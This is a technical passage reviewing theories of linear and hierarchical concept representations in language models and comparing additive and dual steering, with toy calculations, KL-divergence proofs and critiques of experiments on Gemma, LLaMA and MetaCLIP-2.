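In a toy vocabulary of three tokens, let g(dog) = (1, 1), g(eagle) = (1, −1) and g(oak) = (0, 0). The unit vector (1, 0) gives 1 for both animals and 0 for "oak", so ℓ_animal = (1, 0). The unit vector along (1, 1) gives √2 for "dog" and 0 for the other two, so ℓ_mammal = (1, 1). Similarly, ℓ_bird = (1, −1). The table starts from ℓ = (0, 0).

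| Vector added to ℓ | P(dog) | P(eagle) | P(oak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| ℓ_animal = (1, 0) | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 |
| ℓ_mammal = (1, 1) | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal = (0, −2) | 0.016 | 0.867 | 0.117 |

The vector for "is an animal" keeps "dog" and "eagle" equally likely, as the definition requires. But steering from mammal to bird raises the total probability of the two animals from 0.667 to 0.883, as the last row shows. The definition allows this because "is an animal" is neither subordinate to mammal⇒bird nor causally separable from it. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) summarises the framework as one in which steering between bird and fish leaves the probability of an animal unchanged, which is a stronger condition than the definition imposes.

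### Categories as polytopes, and the hierarchy theorem

Because the vectors have lengths as well as directions, we can add and subtract them. The difference ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal represents the contrast mammal⇒bird. A category with several values, such as {mammal, bird, fish, reptile}, is represented as a polytope (a flat-sided shape) whose corners are the vectors for those values.

Park and colleagues prove that if the model can produce every distribution over the k values of a category, the polytope is a simplex, the simplest shape with k corners. A simplex is a triangle for three values and a tetrahedron for four. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, no movement along that line could make fish more likely without also changing the odds of mammals against birds. In a triangle, moving towards the fish corner at right angles to the opposite side makes fish more likely and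 leaves those odds unchanged.

The hierarchy theorem describes how the levels fit together. If z is subordinate to w, and both have vector representations, then

ℓ_w·(ℓ_z − ℓ_w) = 0

The vector ℓ_mammal is the sum of ℓ_animal and a perpendicular part that distinguishes mammals from other animals. In the toy vocabulary, that part is (0, 1). The proof first shows that ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal is a steering vector for the contrast between other animals and mammals, since adding it raises the logits of mammals, lowers those of other animals and leaves all other logits unchanged. This contrast is subordinate to "is an animal", so adding ℓ_animal must not affect it. Therefore ℓ_animal and ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal are perpendicular under the causal inner product.

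It also follows that ℓ_animal and the contrast ℓ_animal − ℓ_plant are both perpendicular to ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal, and that successive steps down the hierarchy, such as from organism to animal and from animal to mammal, are perpendicular to each other.

The last step of the proof assumes that the steering vector for a contrast points the same way as the differences between its words. The earlier work derived this property for concepts with counterfactual pairs, which "mammal" and "other animal" do not have. Without that property the theorem can fail. For example, replacing each toy vector (x, y) with (x, x + y) and changing ℓ to match leaves all probabilities the same. The tokens move to (1, 2), (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the rule for lengths now gives ℓ_animal = (1, 0) and ℓ_mammal = (0, 2). The difference ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal = (−1, 2) makes an angle of 117° with ℓ_animal. The right angle therefore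 depends on the choice of inner product as well as on the model.

### The estimates from WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the theory mainly on Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and uses 2,048-dimensional vectors. They took their concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges groups of synonyms in a hierarchy. For each group, they collected its words and those of all the groups below it, then added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept the 593 noun groups and 364 verb groups with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, for a total of 957 concepts. Their LLaMA-3-8B results cover only the noun hierarchy.

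Exact vectors would require "cat" to be precisely as much an animal as "dog", and Park and colleagues don't expect training to produce that. They look for a direction along which the words in a set lie close together and far from other words. Their estimator is a form of linear discriminant analysis:

ℓ_w = (u·E[g_w]) u, where u points along Cov(g_w)†E[g_w]

Here g_w is the vector of a random word from Y(w), and † marks a pseudo-inverse, which replaces the inverse when a matrix may not have one. They fitted each vector to 70% of the words and tested it on the other 30%. The theory predicts that the projection of a word, divided by the length of ℓ_w, is 1 for words in the set and 0 for others. For most concepts, this value was near 1 for held-out words and near 0 for random words. When they shuffled the vectors among the tokens, the value for held-out words fell to about 0. A vector fitted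 to some words for mammals therefore also picks out other words for mammals, which it could not do if the fit had only memorised its examples.

The test of the off-target condition is smaller. Park and colleagues added the unit vector for a parent contrast and calculated how the log-odds changed for every pair of words in that contrast and in a child contrast. They report the mean and standard deviation over the pairs for three cases.

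| Parent contrast added | Change in its own log-odds | Child contrast | Change in the child's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant⇒animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal⇒reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid⇒solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal⇒food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist⇒contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete⇒player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The child contrasts barely change on average, but the definition requires every pair to stay fixed, and the standard deviations are above 1. A change of 1.2 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 3.3, so the plant⇒animal vector can considerably shift the odds of a particular mammal against a particular reptile. Park and colleagues also estimated the vectors for these three cases from the full word sets, so no words were held out. As in the earlier work on word pairs, the change in log-odds at the final layer doesn't depend on the text, so this is a calculation on the unembedding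 vectors rather than a test of the model's behaviour.

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* tests the hierarchy theorem by measuring the cosine between each parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors. The cosines were close to 0 for the noun and verb hierarchies in Gemma and for the noun hierarchy in LLaMA-3. They were no longer close to 0 when the noun vectors were centred but the covariance matrix was not applied, so that the cosines used the ordinary dot product.

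In one of two controls for this result, replacing the parent with a random concept moved the cosine far from 0. This control is easy to pass, since subtracting an unrelated vector leaves a difference that points away from that vector. If the two vectors are perpendicular and of equal length, the cosine between the difference and the subtracted vector is −0.71.

Shuffling the vectors among the tokens is a more demanding control, but at first it also gave cosines near 0, because every word for a mammal is also in the set for animals. If the word vectors are random, perpendicular and of squared length d, and each concept is estimated by the average of its words' vectors, then the average for a parent with N words has squared length d/N. The dot product of the child's average with the parent's is also d/N, so the difference between the two averages is perpendicular to the parent's whatever the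 words mean. Park and colleagues then drew a separate 70% sample of words for each concept, so that a child's words were no longer all in its parent's set. The cosines stayed near 0 for the real vectors but moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones. Shared words therefore do not explain the whole result, though this control does not address the broader objection that high dimension alone produces the geometry.

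Concepts close together in WordNet had similar vectors in Gemma, but the theorem alone does not imply this similarity. Park and colleagues say their theory predicts it, because the mammal and bird vectors both contain the animal vector. In the toy vocabulary, however, ℓ_mammal = (1, 1) and ℓ_bird = (1, −1) share that component and are still perpendicular, because their other components cancel it in the inner product.

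Nava and Wyart offer a simpler cause. They found that words close together in WordNet occur near each other in text more often than chance predicts. In their fit for a small hierarchy of organisms, this excess falls by about 71% with each step along the tree. They prove that if the excess is positive and shrinks with distance, the main axes of variation in word vectors built from these counts separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, before finer ones. They found this pattern in word2vec, the family of word vectors that includes skip-gram, and in Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors. Their argument uses no off-target condition, so an approximate right angle between levels is weak evidence that a model meets one. The intervention results are more direct evidence of whether it does.

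### Concepts that no single token expresses

Word sets still require each word to be a single token, and they don't cover truthfulness. Nguyen and Leng define a binary concept without reference to words, as a unit vector in a "canonical" space. They estimate this vector from pairs of texts, such as a question with a correct answer and the same question with an incorrect one. For each pair, they take the difference between the model's internal vectors h⁺ and h⁻.

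Their method, SAND (short for Sum of Activation-base Normalized Difference), treats these differences, scaled to length one, as random draws around the concept's true direction μ. The assumed distribution is the von Mises–Fisher, a counterpart of the normal distribution for directions, with density proportional to exp(κμ·x), where κ sets how tightly the draws cluster. The log-likelihood depends on μ only through κμ·Σxᵢ, so the most likely μ points along the sum of the draws:

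μ ∝ Σ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ) / ‖h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ‖

A second version measures the lengths in the denominator using the covariance of the unembedding vectors. The widely used mean-difference method doesn't divide by these lengths, so longer differences count for more. For the differences (3, 0) and (0, 1), the mean difference points 18° from the first axis, while SAND points 45° from it. In Nguyen and Leng's comparison, however, the methods gave very similar directions.

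The main experiment used SAND to estimate a direction for truthfulness from six questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions with tempting false answers. Reading LLaMA-2's internal vectors along this direction gave 62.3% accuracy, averaged over three model sizes. A direction from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the axis of greatest variation, gave 60.7%, and standard prompting gave 32.3%. On four other question sets, SAND was more accurate than PCA by 0.3 points (CommonsenseQA) to 5 points (OpenBookQA), again averaged over three model sizes. On a fifth, RACE, Nguyen and Leng compare the two methods only for the smallest model, where SAND was 4 points more accurate.

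Nguyen and Leng repeated the steering test with "king", "queen" and "King" on LLaMA-2-7B. SAND's vectors for gender and capitalisation moved the log-odds in the expected directions, and its French⇒Spanish vector moved them very little. PCA's vectors for gender and capitalisation moved them the wrong way. A principal component has no natural sign, so that failure may partly reflect how Nguyen and Leng chose the sign. PCA's French⇒Spanish vector also pushed the output towards capitals, and reversing its sign would not fix that.

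Nguyen and Leng restate the off-target condition when they describe what a good steering vector does, but neither their definition nor their estimator includes it. Under their definition, every unit vector counts as a concept, and their estimate converges on whatever the pairs have in common. In the truthfulness experiment, LLaMA-2-Chat-13B generated the false answers, while the correct ones came with the benchmark, so each pair could differ in style as well as truth. The benchmark scores show that the direction carries information about truth, but not what else adding it to the model would change. The plots for "king" and "queen" at least track one other concept, but truthfulness has no matching pair of tokens on which to run that check.

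In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) look for directions that represent membership in a hierarchy. They study names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", in the middle layers of four models. For a prompt such as "Osaka is part of", they fit a linear map from the model's vector for "Osaka" to its vector for "Japan", then use the map's approximate inverse to get a direction for "part of Japan". In Llama 3.1 8B, these directions identified the correct parent in 52% to 93% of cases, depending on the subject area.

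To test causation, they subtracted the direction for the true parent and added the direction for a different parent, for example to move Paris from France to Germany. They counted an edit as a success if the new parent became more probable than the old one, which happened in 35% to 67% of cases. This measure ignores every other output, so an edit that made both countries very unlikely would still count as long as Germany was more probable than France.

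### Attributes and their intersections

In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong builds concepts from attributes rather than from sets of words. For example, a bird can fly, has feathers and lays eggs, and an eagle can also hunt. The idea comes from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that starts from a table of objects and their attributes. A formal concept pairs a set of objects with a set of attributes. The attributes are exactly those that all the objects share, and the objects are exactly those that have all the attributes.

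Xiong gives each attribute m a direction d_m and a threshold. An object has the attribute if its vector v lies beyond the threshold along that direction. If a single shift of the vectors can absorb all the thresholds, a concept with the attribute set Y is the region

R(Y) = {v : v·d_m ≥ 0 for every m in Y}

Each attribute selects one half of the space, and a concept is the region where the halves selected by its attributes overlap. Combining the attributes of two concepts gives their meet, the region that belongs to both. Their join is the smallest concept that contains them both. Xiong's method ranked "predator", "canine" and "mammal" among the top terms for the join of "dog" and "wolf".

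Xiong proves that such directions and thresholds always produce a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a meet and a join. But the proof applies to any table of yes-or-no entries, including one made from random directions, so support for the hypothesis has to come from how well the regions match real categories.

For that test, Xiong took animals, plants, foods, events and cognition from WordNet and had GPT-4o choose the attributes and label the objects. Xiong then used linear discriminant analysis to find a direction for each attribute from the final-layer vectors of LLaMA3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. These directions recovered the labels with F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 69.7% to 83.2%, compared with 50.1% to 68.4% for a baseline that used average vectors and about 45% to 50% for random directions. For predicting which concepts contain which others,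 F1 scores were 57.1% to 77.1%. The method beat the average-vector baseline in 14 of 15 comparisons, losing only on plants in Mistral-7B.

Xiong keeps the off-target condition, calling it "causal selectivity", but applies it only to causally separable attributes, not to the subordinate ones that Park and colleagues added. Although the theory is about hierarchies, a vector for "is a bird" could therefore make eagles more likely than sparrows without violating this condition.

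The experiments read vectors but never steer the model, so they don't test the condition. The fitted directions could also mix attributes, just as a probe for French can pick up gender. If most flying animals in the data have feathers, steering with the direction for flight could favour "eagle" over "bat".

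## The view that off-target probabilities must stay fixed

The guarantees of the log-odds theory all concern ratios between the probabilities of chosen tokens. But a model's output depends on the probabilities themselves, which can change a great deal while a chosen ratio stays the same. Park, Choe and Veitch raised this objection to their own earlier work in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (ICML 2026, with Todd Nief), writing that "logit differences are not probabilities." Equal changes in log-odds can also correspond to very different changes in probability, as in the earlier table for "He is my".

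Park and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard. Steering from male to female should move probability from "king" to "queen" and leave the probability of a neutral token such as "friend" unchanged. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) provides independent evidence that common methods fall short of such a standard. It describes a way to work out how a given sentence would have read if the model had produced it after an intervention, using the same random draws. Its experiments showed "considerable undesired side effects" from commonly used techniques.

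### How "friend" loses probability while its log-odds stay fixed

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with γ(king) = (0, 0), γ(queen) = (1, 0) and γ(friend) = (0, 1), and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 after some text. The goal is to raise "queen" to 90% of the combined probability of "king" and "queen". The table shows three ways to do this.

| | P(king) | P(queen) | P(friend) | Log-odds, "friend" against "king" | Log-odds, "friend" against "queen" |
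|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 | −1.10 | 0 |
| Additive steering along (1, 0) | 0.097 | 0.871 | 0.032 | −1.10 | −3.30 |
| Additive steering along (1, 1) | 0.053 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 2.20 | 0 |
| Ideal result | 0.080 | 0.720 | 0.200 | 0.92 | −1.28 |

Additive steering along (1, 0) raises the logit of "queen" by 3.30 and leaves the other two logits unchanged. The log-odds of "friend" against "king" therefore stay at −1.10. But "friend" loses five sixths of its probability, because the larger weight of "queen" increases the softmax denominator. Steering along (1, 1) instead keeps the ratio of "friend" to "queen" fixed and more than doubles the probability of "friend". Both ratios change in the ideal result.

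This example does not contradict the 2024 intervention theorem of Park and colleagues, which covers only causally separable concepts and guarantees nothing about neutral tokens.

To reach the ideal result from the starting point, λ has to move by (3.30, 2.01). The second number is the change in the log-odds of "friend" against "king". If "friend" is to keep its probability while "king" falls from 0.6 to 0.08, this change must be log(0.6/0.08) = 2.01. It depends on where "king" started, as three texts with the same ideal result show:

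| Starting probabilities of "king", "queen", "friend" | Change in λ that gives 0.08, 0.72, 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | (3.30, 2.01) |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | (2.20, 1.61) |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | (1.10, 0.92) |

The three changes differ in direction as well as length, so no single steering vector is right for all three texts, even if its strength is adjusted for each one. Adding (3.30, 2.01) in the third case would lower the probability of "friend" from 0.2 to 0.084.

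The expected unembedding vector, however, does move in a constant direction. It is the average of the three token vectors, weighted by their probabilities, which in this vocabulary is (P(queen), P(friend)). For the first text, it starts at (0.2, 0.2) and has to end at (0.72, 0.2), a move of 0.52 times (1, 0). For the second and third texts, the moves are 0.32 and 0.12 times (1, 0). Park and colleagues' method, dual steering, generalises this observation.

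### The off-target distribution

To measure what steering does to everything but the target concept, Park and colleagues merge each counterfactual pair into one item and keep every neutral token as it is. The probabilities of the resulting items form the off-target distribution, P^Z:

P^Z(pair i) = P(yᵢ⁰) + P(yᵢ¹)

P^Z(y) = P(y), for a neutral token y

Here yᵢ⁰ and yᵢ¹ are the two tokens of pair i, such as "king" and "queen". In the example, the off-target distribution starts at 0.8 for the pair and 0.2 for "friend". Additive steering along (1, 0) changes it to 0.968 and 0.032, a KL divergence of about 0.21 nats from the start, compared with zero in the ideal result.

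The target concept has a distribution of its own, P^W, which gives the probabilities of male and female. A distribution over tokens is concept-factorizable if these two distributions are enough to rebuild it:

P(yᵢʷ) = P^W(w) × P^Z(pair i)

Suppose that after "He is my" a model gives "father" a probability of 0.3, "mother" 0.1, "uncle" 0.3, "aunt" 0.1 and "friend" 0.2. The female word has a quarter of each pair's total of 0.4, so the distribution factorizes with P^W(female) = 0.25. If "uncle" and "aunt" had 0.2 each, the female share would be a quarter in one pair and a half in the other, and no single P^W would fit both. With only one pair, as in the three-token example, every distribution factorizes.

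For a factorizable distribution, ideal steering changes P^W and leaves P^Z alone. In the first version of "He is my", raising the female share to 90% gives probabilities of 0.04 for "father", 0.36 for "mother", 0.04 for "uncle" and 0.36 for "aunt", while "friend" stays at 0.2.

### Two kinds of straight line

The function that takes λ to the expected unembedding vector is the dual map:

φ(λ) = E[γ | λ]

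The vectors λ and φ(λ) are two sets of coordinates for the same next-token distribution. Each λ gives one φ, and if every change in λ changes the probabilities, each reachable φ comes from only one λ. A straight line in one set of coordinates is generally a curve in the other.

Primal interpolation between two texts averages their context embeddings at the midpoint. This also averages the logits, so each token's probability becomes proportional to the geometric mean of its two original probabilities. Dual interpolation instead averages the two expected unembedding vectors at the midpoint.

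Suppose one text gives "Paris" 0.80, "Berlin" 0.05 and "the" 0.15, and another gives them 0.05, 0.80 and 0.15. If two-dimensional vectors can produce every distribution over the three tokens, the midpoints are:

| Midpoint | P(Paris) | P(Berlin) | P(the) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primal | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.273 |
| Dual | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.150 |

Primal interpolation favours tokens that both texts allow, so "the" becomes more likely than it was under either text. Dual interpolation takes an ordinary average. Park and colleagues compare primal interpolation to an AND and dual interpolation to an OR. They found the same pattern in MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with images, when they interpolated between the captions "a black dog" and "a white dog". The primal midpoint strongly favoured an image of a black-and-white dog, while the dual midpoint divided the probability among the images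 that suited either caption.

They also prove that the primal midpoint has the smallest average KL divergence from itself to the two ends (reverse KL), while the dual midpoint has the smallest average divergence from the two ends to itself (forward KL). With a real vocabulary, the model usually can't produce the exact average of two distributions, because there are far more tokens than dimensions. Of the distributions it can produce, dual interpolation gives the one with the smallest forward KL from that average.

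Steering offers the same choice of coordinates. If β is the weight vector of a linear probe for the target concept, additive steering moves in a straight line in λ, while dual steering moves in a straight line in φ:

additive: λₜ = λ₀ + tβ

dual: φ(λₜ) = φ(λ₀) + tβ

Park and colleagues argue that additive steering with a probe adds two different types of vector. A probe's weights multiply λ, so they are the same type of vector as the unembedding vectors, not the same type as λ. Yao and colleagues made a similar point about coordinates, and dual steering is consistent with it. If every unembedding vector is transformed by a matrix A, then so are φ and β, and adding them still makes sense.

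### The proof that dual steering disturbs the rest least

Suppose we steer a context embedding λ₀ to a point on the hyperplane β·λ = c, where the probe has the desired value. By the first part of Park and colleagues' two-part theorem, if a point λ̂ on this hyperplane minimizes the forward KL divergence D(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ̂), then φ(λ̂) = φ(λ₀) + tβ for some number t.

The proof uses the earlier formula for KL divergence in terms of the log-normaliser A. Only the terms A(λ) and −φ(λ₀)·λ depend on λ. Because φ is the gradient of A, the gradient of the divergence with respect to λ is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀). At the minimum λ̂, a small step along the hyperplane cannot change the divergence to first order, so (φ(λ̂) − φ(λ₀))·v = 0 for every direction v with β·v = 0. The only vectors perpendicular to all such v are multiples of β, so φ(λ̂) − φ(λ₀) is a multiple of β.

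The second part also assumes that the probe is exact, meaning it gives the concept's true probability for every λ, and that the distributions are concept-factorizable at λ₀ and everywhere on the hyperplane. Under these assumptions, λ̂ also has the smallest off-target divergence, D(P^Z_λ₀ ‖ P^Z_λ), of any point on the hyperplane.

To see why, write P₀ for the starting distribution and P for the steered one. For a token in pair i with concept value w, factorization splits the log-ratio into two:

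log [P₀(yᵢʷ) / P(yᵢʷ)] = log [P₀^W(w) / P^W(w)] + log [P₀^Z(pair i) / P^Z(pair i)]

For a neutral token there is only an off-target part. Averaging these log-ratios over P₀ gives

D(P₀ ‖ P) = m₀ D(P₀^W ‖ P^W) + D(P₀^Z ‖ P^Z)

where m₀ is the total probability of all the pairs before steering. On the hyperplane, β·λ is fixed, so an exact probe fixes P^W. The number m₀ belongs to the starting distribution, so steering cannot change it. The whole first term is therefore constant, and whichever point minimises the total also minimises the off-target term.

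The three-token example meets both assumptions, with β = (1, 0) as an exact probe. The target term is 0.8 × 1.191 = 0.953 nats whenever "queen" ends up with 90% of the pair's combined probability. Dual steering adds nothing to this, while additive steering along (1, 0) adds 0.213 nats.

The theorem guarantees only the best reachable result, which may still be imperfect. Three tokens with two-dimensional vectors allow every distribution, but Gemma-3-4B, the language model in Park and colleagues' tests, has about 262,000 tokens and vectors with a few thousand entries, so it cannot produce every distribution. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit for a different kind of ideal distribution. Adding vectors just before the unembedding step can produce only a restricted family of distributions, which generally does not contain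 the ideal one.

### Why the order of the KL divergence matters

Reversing the divergence gives an almost identical formula:

D(P ‖ P₀) = m D(P^W ‖ P₀^W) + D(P^Z ‖ P₀^Z)

Now the weight m is the total probability of the pairs after steering, so it depends on how the model is steered. A method that minimises the reverse KL can reduce the first term by moving probability from the pairs to neutral tokens, even though that increases the second term.

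| Result, with "queen" at 90% of the pair | P(friend) | Reverse KL, target term | Reverse KL, off-target term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive steering along (1, 0) | 0.032 | 0.921 | 0.125 |
| Dual steering | 0.200 | 0.761 | 0 |
| Smallest reverse KL | 0.393 | 0.578 | 0.098 |

The last row has the smallest total, about 0.68 nats compared with 0.76 for dual steering, but it nearly doubles the probability of "friend". Additive steering along (1, 0.9) also produces this row. In general, additive steering along a vector δ gives the smallest reverse KL among distributions with the same value of δ·φ. The proof is the one above with λ and φ exchanged.

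Park and colleagues use this to explain why additive steering leaks probability to unrelated tokens. The explanation fits steering along (1, 0.9) but not along (1, 0), where "friend" loses probability to the pair. Whether unrelated tokens gain or lose probability depends on the steering vector, so leakage is only one way additive steering can go wrong.

Entesari and colleagues treat reverse KL as the standard penalty when a method adapts a model's output to a reward without retraining. If any distribution is allowed, the best one multiplies each response's original probability by exp(reward / penalty weight), then rescales the total to 1. When the response is a single token and only "queen" earns a reward, this is exactly additive steering along (1, 0), which raises P(queen) to 0.871 with the smallest possible reverse KL.

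So additive steering along (1, 0) is reasonable for someone who wants more of the word "queen" and may not mind that "friend" becomes rare. Park and colleagues' argument for forward KL depends on a different aim, which is only to replace male words with female ones, and for that aim the drop in "friend" is a problem.

### Taking the steps

To carry out dual steering, a program has to find the λ that corresponds to each new φ. Park and colleagues do this in small steps. For a small change Δλ, the change in φ is approximately

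φ(λ + Δλ) − φ(λ) ≈ Cov[γ | λ] Δλ

where Cov[γ | λ] is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the current token probabilities. To move φ by a small multiple ε of β, the program solves Cov[γ | λ] Δλ = εβ. It then recomputes the covariance at the new λ and repeats.

In the three-token example, the solution always points along (1, q), where q is the current share of "queen" within the pair. The path therefore gradually turns from the direction (1, 0.25) to (1, 0.9).

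The 2024 recipe for a steering vector, λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it is the first step of dual steering from a text that makes all tokens equally likely. For the three tokens, it gives the direction (1, 0.5). Adding that vector until "queen" has 90% of the pair's combined probability leaves "friend" at 0.148. The off-target divergence is 0.01 nats, compared with 0.21 for steering along (1, 0). The older recipe avoids most of the off-target change in this example, even though its derivation doesn't involve neutral tokens. But it uses the same weights for every text, and a real text makes most of the vocabulary extremely unlikely.

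Entesari and colleagues derive the same covariance matrix as a measure of how much a step changes the next-token distribution. For a small Δλ, the KL divergence is about half the variance of the resulting logit changes, with each token weighted by its current probability. This approximation is the same for forward and reverse KL, so the choice between them matters only for larger steps. At the start of the example, the variance is 0.16 for (1, 0) and 0.15 for (1, 0.25), so additive steering changes the distribution only slightly more than the dual step does. At the ideal end point, the variance is 0.20 for (1, 0) and 0.07 for (1, 0.9).

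Additive steering can add any vector to λ, but dual steering can't move φ arbitrarily far, because φ is a weighted average of the unembedding vectors and must stay within the region they enclose. In the example, this region is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If φ moves from (0.2, 0.2) along (1, 0), it reaches the edge after a distance of 0.6. At the edge, "king" would have a probability of exactly zero, which no finite λ can produce.

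Real texts often start close to such an edge. If nearly all the probability is on "father" and "uncle", for example, the covariance matrix has almost no variance except along the difference between those two words' vectors. The equation for the step then has no usable solution, because no reasonable Δλ moves φ from "father" towards "mother".

Park and colleagues fix this by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix I. Each round of their algorithm does the following:

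1. Compute the covariance Cov[γ | λ].
2. Solve (Cov[γ | λ] + αI)v = β for v.
3. Replace λ with λ + ηv/‖v‖, where η is a fixed step size.

They set α to 0.005 and stopped when the target concept first reached a probability of 0.9999. When the model is nearly certain of one token, the covariance is tiny compared with αI, so v is close to β/α and the algorithm begins with ordinary additive steering. This spreads the probability over more tokens, which raises the variance along β until the dual step becomes possible. This matches measurements of the path, in which the alignment between β and the change in φ was poor at first, improved over the first few steps, and worsened again as φ approached another edge.

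Regularising with αI makes the path depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, which the theory was meant to avoid. The exact step gives the same probabilities in every coordinate system that leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but αI is a multiple of the identity only in the coordinates the program uses to store the vectors.

To save computation, Park and colleagues used only the 20,000 most likely tokens at each step, which left almost no error in the covariance matrix. They solved the equation with the conjugate gradient method, which uses only matrix-vector products and never builds the full covariance matrix. About 20 iterations per step were enough.

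### The tests on Gemma-3-4B and MetaCLIP-2

For the language model, Park and colleagues collected over 300 token pairs, using Claude to identify the base forms of verbs. The concepts included verb⇒third-person ("maintain" and "maintains"), verb⇒ing, verb⇒past and English⇒French. They took contexts from 10,000 passages of web text and kept those whose three most likely next tokens all belonged to the base group, or all to the target group, and had a combined probability of at least 0.7.

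For MetaCLIP-2, the text is a caption, and the softmax runs over a fixed set of images instead of tokens. The images were photographs from the COCO dataset and synthetic pictures of coloured shapes. A picture of a dog and a bicycle is paired with one of a cat and a bicycle. A picture of a dog and a cat has no counterpart, so it counts as neutral.

The steering directions were mean differences. The primal mean difference subtracts the average λ of contexts that express the base value from the average λ of those that express the target value. The dual mean difference does the same with φ. Park and colleagues ran both additive and dual steering with each direction and compared them at equal probabilities of the target concept. They measured off-target change in three ways:

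- **Pair mass:** the total probability of all the counterfactual pairs, which should stay constant.
- **Off-target KL:** the divergence D(P^Z_λ₀ ‖ P^Z_λ) between the off-target distributions before and after steering.
- **Rank change:** the change in 1/rank of each off-target item, weighted by its starting probability. An item with probability 0.3 that falls from first to second place adds 0.3 × (1 − 1/2) = 0.15.

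The measures can give different results. In the three-token example, additive steering along (1, 0) produces an off-target KL of 0.21 nats but no rank change, because the pair ranks above "friend" throughout.

With the dual mean difference, dual steering did better than additive steering on all three measures for English⇒French in Gemma, for yellow⇒green in the synthetic pictures, and for carrot⇒broccoli in the photographs. In one example, the text ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and the aim was to shift probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Additive steering gave much of the probability to "to" partway through, while dual steering moved it directly between the verb forms. When Park and colleagues steered the caption "a photo of one cat" towards dogs, additive steering made the picture of a cat with a dog the most likely image for part of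 the path.

These comparisons favour dual steering slightly more than they appear to. The dual mean difference is a difference between expected unembedding vectors, so adding it to λ is the mismatch that the theory warns against. In theory, dual steering also minimises the off-target KL, so the other two measures are more informative. Because both methods used the mean differences, the tests don't show whether dual steering beats the older vector Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W.

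The primal mean difference is a fairer choice for additive steering, since the 2024 definition of a steering vector is also based on differences between contexts. With this direction, additive steering kept the pair mass steady and the off-target KL low for several concepts. Park and colleagues explain this through the reverse-KL formula: if the pair mass m hardly changes, the target term is nearly constant, so additive steering also comes close to minimising the off-target term. The pair mass stays steady when almost all the probability starts on the pairs and the steering vector favours every token in the pairs over every neutral one. Even then, the ranking of the off-target items could change a lot, and dual steering kept it more stable.

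The choice of contexts may have made such cases more common, since words from the pairs initially had at least 0.7 of the probability. The results are weaker evidence about texts in which neutral words are most likely, such as one that could continue with "friend", "colleague" or "father". All the tests also changed the vector immediately before the softmax, whereas steering usually acts on earlier layers, as *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out.

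### An ideal probe and equal log-odds

The second part of the theorem depends on two demanding assumptions. Wang and colleagues prove that a distribution is concept-factorizable if and only if every pair has the same log-odds. For example, if "queen" is three times as likely as "king", then "woman" must be three times as likely as "man".

The 2024 theory does not imply this. Its measurement theorem gives the log-odds of pair i as αᵢλ·γ_W, and αᵢ can differ between pairs. If α is 1 for "king" and "queen" and 2 for "man" and "woman", then at λ·γ_W = 1 the female word has 73% of the first pair's probability and 88% of the second's. The two log-odds are equal only when λ·γ_W = 0, where both pairs are evenly split.

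The theorem requires factorization everywhere on the hyperplane β·λ = c, which implies an even stronger condition. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two unembedding vectors of pair i. Equal log-odds mean that (dᵢ − dⱼ)·λ = 0 for every λ on the hyperplane. Unless c is zero, the vectors on the hyperplane span the whole space, so dᵢ and dⱼ must be equal. The difference between "queen" and "king" would have to equal the difference between "woman" and "man" in length as well as direction, as in the word arithmetic of 2013.

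Fortunately, the conclusion needs less than this. Without any factorization, the forward KL still splits into an off-target term and one target term for each pair:

D(P₀ ‖ P) = D(P₀^Z ‖ P^Z) + Σᵢ P₀^Z(pair i) D(sᵢ⁰ ‖ sᵢ)

Here sᵢ⁰ and sᵢ are the shares of the two tokens within pair i, before and after steering. If the probe is γ_W itself, then fixing λ·γ_W fixes the log-odds αᵢλ·γ_W of every pair, whatever its αᵢ. All the target terms are then constant, so dual steering still gives the smallest off-target divergence on the hyperplane. This guarantee therefore holds even when unequal factors αᵢ break concept-factorizability. Unequal factors do make the measurement harder to interpret, because the overall probability of the target concept then depends on which pairs have the most probability as well as on λ·γ_W.

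The problem is more serious when the differences point in different directions, because the probe's reading no longer determines each pair's log-odds. Wang and colleagues give an example with d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1). If steering moves λ along the line (t, 2t), the two log-odds are t and 2t, which are equal only at t = 0. In real models the differences are only roughly parallel, as the LLaMA-2 tests showed, so the guarantee can only be approximate.

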